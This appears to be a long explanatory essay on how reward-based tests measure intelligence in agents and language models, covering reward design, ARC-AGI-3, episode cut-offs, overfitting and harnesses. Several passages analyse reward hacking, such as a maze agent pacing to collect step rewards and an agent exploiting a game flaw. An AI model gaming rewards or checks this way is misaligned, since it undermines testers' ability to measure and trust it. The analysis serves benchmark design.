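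In the end they capped the total reward at 1 instead of using discounting. Discounting prevents the total from becoming infinite, but it also favors earlier rewards. The cap limits the total directly and lets each environment give rewards early or late.

Some critics thought it unrealistic to assume that rewards from the universe would stay within such a cap. Legg and Hutter replied that the universe does not itself issue rewards. When someone touches something hot, for example, the pain arises in the person. They said a more accurate framework would have a third component, a "goal system" that interprets the state of the environment and issues rewards, and the cap would apply to that. They treated the goal system as part of the environment to keep the theory simple.

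### Why a capped total is hard to use in a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that when total reward is capped, environments usually give out most of it early, because leaving a large share for later generally requires a longer program. Agents will then rush to collect the reward before it runs out.

The game with halving rewards shows how little this leaves for learning. A robot that always presses the first button is right a third of the time and can expect a total of 1/3. Another agent guesses for the first five paid rounds, works out the rule and never makes another mistake. But those five rounds carry 31/32 of the total, so it can expect only

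1/3 × 31/32 + 1/32 ≈ 0.35

If every correct press scored 1, the learner would expect about 97 points in 100 rounds and the robot 33.

Averaging the rewards doesn't help if their total can't exceed 1, because the average over n rounds then can't exceed 1/n. It is at most 0.01 after 100 rounds, and it tends to zero as n grows for every agent, however capable. Without the cap, but with all rewards still positive, totals grow with the length of the test even for an agent that acts at random, so a high score may only mean that the test was long.

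### Balanced environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let each reward range from −1 to 1, score the agent by its average reward per round, and admit only balanced environments, in which an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of zero. This excludes "hostile" environments, where random actions lose points on average, and "benevolent" ones, where they gain points. A positive average therefore means the agent did better than chance, however long the test was.

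They illustrate this with another three-button game. A white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell scores 1, the black ball's cell −1 and the empty cell 0. In each round the environment picks one of four arrangements with equal probability:

| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
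| Empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| White, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2, because the white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses button 2 averages −1/4, as does one that always presses button 3. A robot that presses at random averages (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4)/3 = 0, so the environment is balanced. An agent that always presses the button for the white ball's cell scores 1 in every round.

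Negative scores need not involve punishment, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider unethical for animals. In this game, the player gets no banana for −1, one for 0 and two for 1. An ape pressing at random therefore averages zero points but still gets an average of one banana per round. More bananas always mean more points, but the ape may be content with one banana per round and see little reason to learn.

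Random play averages zero in every balanced environment, but the best possible average can vary. If it is 1 in one environment and 0.05 in another, the second will hardly affect the overall score. Balance also depends on the controls. If the game had a fourth button that did the same as button 1, random play would average 1/8, so the environment would no longer be balanced even though the task was the same.

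### Can every goal be written as a reward?

A test of this kind can cover all goals only if every goal can be expressed as a reward. Richard Sutton proposed this as the "reward hypothesis": everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles that lead to different histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the goal if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions:

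| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than one between B and C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
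| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step |

The first four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a number u can express how good each complete history is. A designer could turn this into a reward by paying the change in u after every step, but might need a record of the whole history to calculate each payment. The fifth condition removes that need. If step t comes before history h, then

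u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is its discount factor.

The completeness condition excludes goals that involve values nobody can rank, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Being unable to rank two things is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes a goal as a reward should know that this rules out such values.

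Other goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the present. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who wants an agent to move around a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward based only on the agent's current cell and move can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others, because the right move depends on which way the agent went before.

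A smaller example shows why. Suppose Bob visits two rooms once each and pushes or pulls a lever in each. He should push one lever and pull the other. In the first room, pushing earns *a* and pulling earns *b*. In the second, pushing earns *c* and pulling earns *d*. The two acceptable plans earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unacceptable plans earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable plans earn more than both unacceptable ones.

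Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. They proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A tester who wants to set the same goal in many environments may therefore have to design a separate reward for each.

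These results are a smaller problem for Legg and Hutter's theory than for everyday software, because the theory's environments can use the entire history to calculate a reward. An environment that records what Bob did with the first lever can reward him for doing the opposite with the second. Designers who use state-based rewards can get the same effect by adding the earlier choice to the state.

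Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Alice wants only one of them, but both earn the same under any reward function. Bowling and colleagues don't count her preference as a goal about outcomes, since both policies produce the same history. For the same reason, no test based on behaviour could distinguish them.

### One reward or several

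Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and economical with energy. To express these goals as one reward, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a given risk of an accident. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on a single number. It replies to David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors, who had claimed that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence, and that a single reward can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

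Weighted combinations don't cover firm limits, though. Suppose the taxi should earn as many points as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route A uses 10 units and earns 5 points, route B uses 14 and earns 9, and route C uses 6 and earns 1. A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi tosses a coin before each trip to choose between two routes. Tossing between A and C averages 8 units and 3 points, while tossing between B and C averages 10 units and 5 points. Both are within the limit, so the toss with B is better because it earns more. This violates independence, so no single reward can represent the goal. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can also violate continuity.

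They also cite a proof that rewards with several components can express strictly more goals than a single number. This is a reason for testers to publish separate results for safety, speed and cost. But testers still have to tell the agent how to balance the three, because an agent that assumes speed matters most is in effect taking a different test from one that assumes safety does.

### Agents that do not pursue the reward

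The formal theory assumes that the agent pursues the reward. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is reasonable for an agent with no goals, but many agents have goals of their own, and a test will underrate them if its rewards don't match those goals.

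Boredom alone can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a person works out the game with the white and black balls at once, follows the white ball for 20 rounds, then gets bored and presses buttons at random for the other 80. Their average is 0.2, well below the 0.5 of a robot that always presses button 1. We can tell from the first 20 rounds that the person understood the game, but not from the total. A curious person who keeps trying the other buttons to see whether the rule has changed would lose points too. In the video-game experiments by Dubey and colleagues, many players gave up on the hardest version even for higher pay, so their failures partly reflect how much effort they thought the money was worth.

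Most testers of language models state the goal in the prompt. The reward then doesn't have to convey the goal and may only supply the score. But the result also depends on whether the model follows the prompt as the tester intended. If the reward doesn't match the instructions, a model may get a low score even though it did exactly what it was told.

### Do language models learn from rewards in the prompt?

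Reinforcement learning usually changes an agent's parameters. But a language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, so the model can improve only by using what is in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning and disagree about whether it happens.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) let a model attempt the same problem many times and showed it all its earlier attempts, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can be combined as (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 such problems at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 49% when it made the attempts independently and 44–47% when it used written self-criticism instead of rewards.

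In this experiment, the rewards shown to the model were separate from the score used to measure its success. GPT-4.1 rated each step of its own solution from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24, and these ratings appeared in the prompt as rewards. A separate program checked the arithmetic and supplied the score, which the model never saw. Performance fell when Song and colleagues removed the reward information, which suggests that the model had been using it.

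Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They showed the model Qwen-3.5-9B its past attempts at programming problems and at *ScienceWorld*, a text game about school science experiments. In some runs they included the true rewards. In others they flipped the rewards so that the best attempts looked worst, replaced them with random values, or left them out. The model improved by almost the same amount in every case. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards, but still far better than without any past attempts.

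They also gave six models identical sets of past attempts at 60 programming problems and changed only the rewards. Seeing past attempts with true rewards improved performance in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. True rewards worked better than both flipped and random rewards in only 14 combinations.

The models seem to have been copying earlier attempts. When Qwen saw ten earlier programs without rewards, the share of its new answers matching one of them rose from 16% to 34%; with true rewards, the share was 30.5%. Labelling every earlier attempt a complete failure lowered it only to about 27%, and telling the model to try something different left it at about 30%. The order of the attempts mattered more than their rewards. Moving the best one to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3% to 13%, while flipping its reward changed the rate by only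 1.4 percentage points.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in six much smaller models, which tended to repeat a command that had just failed. The models received error messages instead of numbers, so the paper doesn't test reward, but telling them not to repeat the command didn't help either.

The size of the models may explain part of the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, none, they acknowledge, with more than 100 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the leading models of 2026. The instructions also differed. Song and colleagues told the model to try something new in some rounds and to build on its best attempts in others. Kwon and colleagues' standard prompt for programming only presented the earlier programs and their success rates.

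In most of these experiments, though, the prompt already described the task, and a model that can program can often judge earlier programs without seeing their rewards. It is therefore sensible for the model to ignore a false reward shown beside a good program. These experiments mostly test whether rewards help a model reach a goal given in the prompt, rather than whether it can learn the goal from rewards alone, as a chimpanzee must when it presses buttons for bananas.

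One of Song and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the chimpanzee's situation. A model had to write abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, and the reward measured how much of the real abstracts' wording it reproduced. Its score kept rising over 200 attempts, while scores from other methods soon levelled off. This is better evidence of learning from a numerical reward, because the model couldn't have known the wording in advance. However, the reward was a form of recall, which can also rise when a text gets longer.

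The game with the two balls would allow a more direct test. The examiner could run it once with points for the white ball and once with points for the black one, using the same prompt both times and mentioning neither ball in it. A model that learns the goal from the reward should end up following a different ball in each version.

### Tests that hide the goal

ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent neither a stated goal nor a running reward. The ARC Prize Foundation wants to test exploring, modelling the environment, planning and "goal-setting", which it defines as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. Finding out what the task is is therefore part of the test, whereas Legg and Hutter saw it as a complication.

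The goal is only partly hidden. The prompt tells language models to win a game, which assumes that the player knows what games are and that winning means reaching some special state. The agent can also see when it has completed the easy first level, which gives it a good clue to what later levels require. An animal would probably need a treat at the end of each level to learn the same thing.

The prompt also leaves out the scoring rule, under which the agent loses credit for using more actions than people do. If the human benchmark for a level is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it gets 25% of the credit. A model that wins after testing every object has followed its instructions, but it scores much lower than one that guesses the goal early and happens to be right. Mentioning in the prompt that the number of actions counts would remove this disadvantage without giving away anything about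 the games.

When an agent fails a test with a hidden goal, the tester can't tell whether it misunderstood the goal or understood it and couldn't reach it. The tester can investigate this by giving the agent more information, as Battleday and colleagues did with DiG-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most of the games without help but won nearly all of them when it was told the rules and the goal. A third condition that revealed only the goal would show how much of the difficulty came from not knowing the goal and how much from not knowing the rules.

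### Raising the score without doing the task

Rewards can also lead an agent away from what the tester intended. Abel and colleagues note that a reward can define the task or supply "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. If the crumbs count towards the total, the agent may pursue them instead of the task.

Suppose an agent in a maze gets 1 point for reaching the exit, which ends the episode, and 0.1 for every step that brings it closer. The exit is 10 steps away and the agent has 100 steps. Walking straight to the exit scores 2 points. Stepping back and forth for all 100 steps scores 5 points without reaching the exit. If the designer also deducts 0.1 for every step away from the exit, stepping back and forth scores nothing and the direct route still scores 2.

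The tester could instead keep the crumbs as a guide and score only whether the agent reaches the exit, much as Song and colleagues kept the final check separate from the rewards in the Game of 24. An agent that steps back and forth would then get no credit. But this wouldn't show that it can't find its way through a maze, since it did what the reward encouraged.

People can also build a system just to score well on a test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite earlier work in which specialised programs did reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. Legg and Hutter argue that such a program could be almost useless for anything else. The ARC Prize Foundation's replay program is an even clearer example, since it doesn't have to work out any rules or goals. Hidden games stop that program, but they don't stop an agent from finding shortcuts during the test.

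The foundation anticipated such shortcuts. It gives the hypothetical example of a level that takes people 20 actions but that an agent completes in two by exploiting a flaw in the game. The foundation limits how much any one level can add to the score so that a single flaw can't dominate the result, but the agent still gets full credit for the level.

In Legg and Hutter's theory, the goal is whatever the environment rewards, so an agent that finds an unexpected way to earn more, such as the two-action solution, has done better. Calling the solution an exploit makes sense only if the designer wanted something the reward did not specify. Someone has to look at what the agent did to decide whether a surprising score reflects intelligence or a badly written reward.

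## Episodes, resets and prior practice: how much learning is tested

An agent may score surprisingly well on a game because it works out the rules quickly, or because it has already played that game or many like it. Whether a test measures quick learning or prior practice depends on where its episodes start and end, how often they repeat, and what the agent did before the first one.

Suppose a room has ten closed doors, with a prize always behind the same one. An agent that doesn't know the right door needs 5.5 tries on average to find it, if it never opens the same door twice. In later episodes, an agent that remembers the door needs one try, while an agent that forgets everything between episodes still needs 5.5. An agent that practised in the room yesterday needs one try from the start.

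If only the first episode counts, the practised agent wins, and the agent that learns ties with the one that forgets. By the tenth episode, the agent that learns has caught up with the practised one, so scoring only that episode can't distinguish them. The examiner has to compare the two episodes to see which agent learned during the test. Even then, the practised agent shows no improvement because it had nothing left to learn, though it could be the fastest learner of the three.

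### True endings and cut-offs

Gymnasium's two flags separate an episode that reaches a natural end from one that merely runs out of time. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give a tiny environment in which this difference decides how the agent should behave. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. B is a trap with no exit, and every step there costs 1 point. With a limit of ten steps, the totals are:

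| Behaviour | Total if the game ends after step 10 | Total if the game continues to step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Never jump | 0 | 0 |
| Jump at step 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Jump at step 1 | −8 | −18 |

If the 10-step limit is part of the game, the best agent jumps at the last moment. If the examiner merely stopped watching at step 10, that jump is a serious mistake that goes unrecorded. An examiner who confuses the two cases will rank the agent that jumped above the one that sensibly stayed put.

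The agent also needs to know which case it is in. State A looks the same at every step, so an agent that reacts only to what it sees can't time its jump and does best by never jumping. An agent that sees a clock, or counts its own steps, can jump at step 10.

Confusing the two cases also affects what an agent learns. Many learning programs keep an estimate, v, of the future reward that each position leads to. After each step, they adjust the estimate for the position they left towards a target, y:

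y = r after a true ending

y = r + γ v(s′) after any other step, including a cut-off

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the position the agent has reached. A program that treats a cut-off as an ending leaves out the second term, so it learns as if the agent would receive no reward after the time limit.

Pardo and colleagues trained three versions of one learning program on a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite one. Each move subtracted 1 point, and each episode lasted at most three steps. The standard version treated the cut-off as the end of the task and didn't receive the remaining time as an input. It always headed for the nearer goal, even with too little time to get there. The second version did receive the remaining time, and it went to the nearer goal when it had enough time and otherwise stayed where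 it was. The third version included the estimated value of continuing past the cut-off, and it learned to head for the 50-point goal. From a square two steps from the smaller goal and four from the larger, the trips are worth 18 and 46 points, but only the shorter one fits into three steps. The second version's behavior is therefore right if the task really ends after three steps, and the third's is right if the task would continue.

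The same happened with a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When it was given the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, which gained distance but made it fall. A version trained to take account of reward after the cut-off learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though it practised in episodes of only 200.

Cut-offs can also distort the scores of language models. The ARC Prize Foundation limits ARC-AGI-3 runs to five times the median human number of actions per level, since a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that needs that many actions gets only 4% of the credit for the level anyway.

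This is true of the level on which the agent gets stuck, but the agent also loses every later level. Suppose an agent would need six times the human number of actions on level 2 of a five-level game and would match people on the other four levels. The limit would cut its score on the game from 87% to 7%, which is the credit for level 1. The limit therefore penalises agents that understand a game late but then play well, and such agents may be common. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes frontier systems as generally playing about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

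### Resets, undo moves and second chances

Legg and Hutter's agent gets only one attempt at each environment. Practical tests usually allow restarts, and some let the agent take back a move. Such tests are open to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's objection that constant second chances make agents greedy and thoughtless.

Suppose an agent has to cross a river by one of two bridges, one of which will collapse. Crossing takes one move, and inspecting the bridges first takes three. A cautious agent always gets across in four moves. A reckless agent picks a bridge at random and crosses at once. If a collapse ends the run, it succeeds only half the time. If it can instead reset the game in one move, it takes the other bridge on its second attempt and needs two moves on average. Inspecting first saves moves on average only if a reset takes more than five.

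When resets carry little penalty, the reckless agent is acting sensibly, because trying a bridge is the quickest way to find out whether it holds. But its good score would be a poor guide to how it behaves where mistakes are permanent, unless the test also checks that it becomes more careful as the penalty for a mistake rises.

Examiners still have practical reasons to allow recovery. A run that ends at the first serious mistake provides no information about the harder levels after it. During training, restarts from varied positions also let an agent experience more of an environment than one long run would, which is why Pardo and colleagues recommend short episodes even for tasks without a natural end.

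After a month of trials, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) announced an undo button for some games because players wanted a simple way to step back. An undo counts as an action, so a wrong move and its reversal use two actions. The trials also let agents carry on indefinitely, and some repeated actions so many times that the recordings of their games grew to tens of gigabytes. ARC Prize therefore decided to add caps and early exits.

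Replaying a whole game is a bigger advantage than undoing a move, because the player starts the second run knowing the rules. In the trials, persistent players eventually found the shortest possible route through each level. ARC Prize therefore compared only first runs, for people as well as machines. It couldn't be sure that people's recorded runs were their first, because they could play anonymously before logging in. For the final benchmark, ARC Prize tested people at a centre in San Francisco. Participants could restart the current level at any time, but they had one attempt at each game and couldn't return to levels they had completed.

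The foundation also keeps an estimate of the fewest actions a player who already knows the rules would need to finish each level. The gap between this estimate and the best first run shows how many actions went into learning the game. If a level takes 20 actions with full knowledge and 35 on the best first run, the player used 15 to find out what to do. A first-run score therefore measures both learning and carrying out a plan.

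### A test that adjusts itself to the agent

An examiner normally has to choose the number, length and difficulty of episodes before knowing anything about the agent. If the environments are too hard, weak agents all score the same, and if they are too easy, strong ones do. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose an "anytime" test that adjusts during the run and can stop whenever the examiner wants a result. It works as follows:

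1. Set the complexity level ξ to 1, the time limit τ to one microsecond and the total score to zero.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that the agent has not yet met in the test, with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act until the time limit, and add its average reward, R, to the total.
4. Change ξ to ξ + ξR/2 and τ to 1.5τ.
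5. Return to step 2 until the examiner stops the test. Then divide the total by the number of environments used.

R lies between −1 and 1, so a perfect result raises the complexity level by half and the worst result halves it. An agent at level 10 that earns 0.8 moves to 14. If it then earns −0.5, it drops to 10.5. An agent with perfect results would pass level 20 after eight environments.

Computer-based adaptive tests for people also make the questions harder after a success and easier after a failure. They usually start at medium difficulty and estimate each question's difficulty from earlier candidates' results. An unknown agent's ability could be far outside the range of earlier candidates, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start with the easiest environments and calculate each environment's difficulty from its Kt-max.

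To discourage cheating, the test ties the size of each change in level to the reward. If any failure lowered the level by a fixed amount, an agent could earn nearly 1 in an easy environment, deliberately earn −0.01 in the next to get an easy one again, and average about 0.5 without ever facing a hard problem. Under the actual rule, an agent that has just earned 1 must earn about −0.67 to return to its old level, for an average of about 0.17. That average is still positive, but the agent can't keep it up forever, because the test never repeats an environment and the easy ones run out.

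The test bans repeating environments mainly to stop agents from doing well by rote memory. The ban also means that even a weak agent eventually gets harder environments, because it uses up the simple ones. Given unlimited time, an agent that acts at random would reach any complexity level. The level therefore can't serve as the score by itself, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use the average reward.

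They establish only one result about how different agents score on the test, which is that a random agent has an expected score of zero. They expect agents that learn to settle at a positive average, because large environments contain many simple patterns they can exploit, but they leave the proof to later work. This conjecture matters because the test keeps raising the complexity for as long as an agent earns positive rewards, so the result of a very long test depends on environments far more complex than those it began with. If rewards in such environments shrink to zero, a mediocre agent and an excellent one will both end up with scores near zero.

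The test also adds environments slowly, because each one lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before. It can run 52 environments in an hour but only 60 in a full day. Most of the extra time goes into longer runs, which give the agent more time to learn each environment but add little variety.

The ban on repeats doesn't cover training before the test. At most about two million programs are 20 bits or shorter, so a developer who knows the reference machine could train an agent on all the simple environments in advance. The agent would then be relying on memory even though it met each environment only once during the test.

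### Skill, knowledge and experience

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless the tester controls for what the system knew beforehand and how much it practised. A developer can produce almost any level of skill by writing the solution into the program or supplying enough training examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) summarises his alternative as the speed at which a system learns new tasks, given limited experience and built-in knowledge.

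Two entries in the 2025 ARC competition show how much prior practice can change a comparison. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry, NVARC, scored 24% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and made heavy use of artificially generated training puzzles. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the winning scores relied on hundreds of thousands of such examples. Another entry, CompressARC, scored only 4%, but it began each puzzle with a small, untrained network and learned from that puzzle alone. It therefore acquired its skill from far less experience than NVARC did.

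Chollet's argument doesn't make it easy to say which system is more intelligent, because that would require a common unit for experience and built-in knowledge. CompressARC had no practice puzzles, but its designers chose a network suited to coloured grids, and nobody knows how many practice puzzles that choice was worth.

Procgen, a benchmark published by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, measured how much practice one kind of agent needed to handle new levels of a game. At the time, most researchers still trained and tested agents on the same games. Procgen consists of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others. Agents trained on few levels often did well on those and badly on new ones. They generally needed 500 to 1,000 training levels to cope with new levels, and in some games as many as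 10,000 to do about equally well on training and new levels. Testing agents only on their training levels would not have revealed this gap. An agent that handles new levels has still learned only one game, so its success is no evidence that it could quickly learn another.

### Overfitting to tasks and to a whole domain

A system overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new cases. The ARC Prize Foundation distinguishes two ways of overfitting to a benchmark. In task-specific overfitting, developers build or train a system with knowledge of particular games and then test it on those same games. In domain-specific overfitting, they prepare it for ARC-style games in general, for example by training it on many imitations. Such a system may do well even on new ARC-style games without getting better at anything else.

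Hidden test games prevent the first problem but not the second. The foundation describes how a developer could cover a whole domain automatically. A model invents puzzles in the style of the public ones, solves them and checks the answers. The developer then trains it on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. If the hidden puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones, most will resemble puzzles the model has already solved.

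The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks. Its main published evidence is a Gemini 3 Deep Think transcript in which the model used ARC's colour code, although the instructions didn't include it. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but weak evidence of how much that material helped. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it affected the scores.

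The competition results are just as hard to interpret. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Developers had another year to practise the same format, but they also had much stronger models to build on.

The foundation changed the role of the public set for ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, and developers trained on the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, and the public games serve only as a demonstration. The official leaderboard excludes scores on them. The foundation also keeps the games' informal names secret, because a name could reveal a goal or a rule.

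To test commercial models, the foundation has to send the games in their private set to the developers' servers. This creates a small risk that the games will leak, so the foundation calls this set "semi-private". The private set for the competition is safer because entries run without internet access.

The private games are harder than the public ones as well as different from them, so when a system does worse on them, it's unclear whether it overfitted to the public games or reached the limit of its ability. Scoring each level against people's performance on the same level corrects for part of the difference in difficulty, since people also need more actions on harder levels. It doesn't correct for games that are harder for machines in particular.

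### What "first contact" can mean

The foundation wants its official scores to show how a system handles a game on "first contact", like a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about ARC-AGI-3. This can mean that the game, its mechanics or the whole format is new. Private games are new as long as they don't leak, and the foundation's designers try to make the mechanics new too by limiting the overlap with the public games. The format can be new only until it becomes public, after which any developer can imitate it.

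The people in the foundation's study also had earlier experience to draw on. They attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so by the later ones they had probably noticed that the first level teaches the controls. Most had presumably played other video games too. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra can't carry lessons from one game to the next, because its notes last for only one game. However, its training could have included far more games than any person has time to play.

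A competition entry by Simon Frieder shows that a system can be well prepared and still learn during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a language model that tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and records confirmed and rejected rules in files. Nobody trained it on the test games, so it has to discover their rules as it plays. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. But he built the system for this benchmark, and six hours into the run, one version switches to weights trained by reinforcement learning. The foundation would classify this as domain-specific preparation, and it keeps such systems off its official leaderboard for general-purpose models.

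Outsiders usually can't see how much preparation a commercial model has had. According to ARC Prize, by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It may learn new games faster than people do, or it may have started with more knowledge of similar games. Either would reduce the number of actions it spends exploring, so the action count can't distinguish between them.

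ARC Prize found that the model kept notes on each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand of its own. Notes in which correct rules replace wrong guesses would be evidence that the model was learning during the game, but they wouldn't show how much its training had narrowed the guesses.

An examiner could learn more by letting the model play each private game a second time with its notes from the first. A much shorter second run would mean that the model had learned a lot during the first. A second run that is only slightly shorter is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned little or may have started with knowledge of the rules. Comparing the runs with the shortest possible solution helps to distinguish these cases. If the first run was much longer than that solution and the second was no shorter, the model failed to learn. If its first runs regularly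 came close to the shortest solution, even in games where the display doesn't show the rules, it probably had much of that knowledge before it started playing.

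## Memory, tools and surrounding software: what counts as the agent

A language model takes in only the text it receives in a single call, and the model itself retains nothing once the reply is finished. It can use notes from an earlier run, or even from its own previous move, only if the software around it has kept them. Legg and Hutter's agent, by contrast, follows a rule, π, that takes in the whole history, so everything since the first round can affect its next move.

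The harness fills this gap. Before each call, it builds the prompt from what it has stored, so the same model can behave like a different agent in a harness that stores different things. Suppose a model in the room with ten doors picks at random among the doors that its prompt doesn't list as tried. With a full record, it needs 5.5 tries on average to find the prize, compared with 7 if the record covers only its last four tries and 10 if there is no record. A model that always works from left to right also averages 5.5, and it needs only its latest try in the prompt. A good method can therefore make up for a short memory, though few tasks allow one this simple.

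### One turn of a game

The harness behind the official ARC-AGI-3 scores of mid-2026 was simple. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describe its parts, and a turn went roughly like this:

1. The game returned a frame, which the harness wrote out as text along with the current level.
2. The harness added the frame to its record of earlier moves. If the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest messages. The model received the rest.
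3. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a visible reply containing a move and perhaps a short note.
4. The harness looked in the reply for the name of a permitted action. A click also needed two coordinates between 0 and 63. If a reply in a structured format was invalid, the harness tried again.
5. The harness sent the action to the game, stored the visible reply and discarded the private reasoning.

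The deletion in step 2 is called rolling truncation. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation has room for at most 42 frames. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions. If a model took as many actions, the conversation would no longer contain the level's first frames by the time it finished.

Discarding the reasoning, by contrast, removes the model's earlier conclusions and plans. Suppose the model sees on turn 12 that its last click removed a red block and set a blue one moving. It concludes that red blocks hold blue ones in place, plans to remove the other two, and replies only "click 20, 31". On turn 13, it can still see the frames and the click, but not the rule or the plan. It can work out the rule again from the same evidence, but it has to do this on every turn and may settle on a different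 plan each time.

The model could avoid losing the rule by writing it into its visible reply. It was told in the original prompt that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that invites such notes more explicitly. A low score with this harness can therefore mean either that the model couldn't work out the game or that it did but didn't write down what it had learned.

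Two features of OpenAI's software change what the model keeps. With retained reasoning, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation, and the harness only has to pass on the identifier of the previous response. With compaction, the software summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. The summary can lose details, but a single line of it can preserve a rule discovered a hundred moves earlier.

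### Two places to draw the boundary

The whole arrangement fits into four lines:

```python
prompt = build(memory, frame)
reply  = model(prompt)
action = extract(reply)
memory = update(memory, frame, reply)
```

Together, these lines are a rule that turns the history into the next action, which is all Legg and Hutter require of an agent. On this reading, the harness is part of the agent, so changing `update` makes a new agent even if the model stays the same. A tester can also treat `model` alone as the agent and assign the other three lines to the interface, in which case the model receives its own notes as observations.

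The formalism allows the harness to be counted as part of either the agent or the environment. This choice does not affect the moves in the game, but it changes what the score measures. When one model gets 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, these are the scores of two agents in the same environment if the harness is part of the agent, or of one agent that met the same task through two interfaces if the harness is part of the environment.

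If the harness is an interface, it should neither add nor hide information about the task. Rolling truncation fails this requirement because it deletes frames that may contain evidence the model needs later. A harness with strategies for this kind of game also fails, because it adds information. Discarding the model's reasoning is less clear-cut, because it removes work the model has already done but hides nothing that came from the game.

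A company buying a finished product has good reason to test the whole system, but a researcher comparing the capabilities of two models needs to separate out the effect of the harness. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 show how hard that is.

### The first official scores

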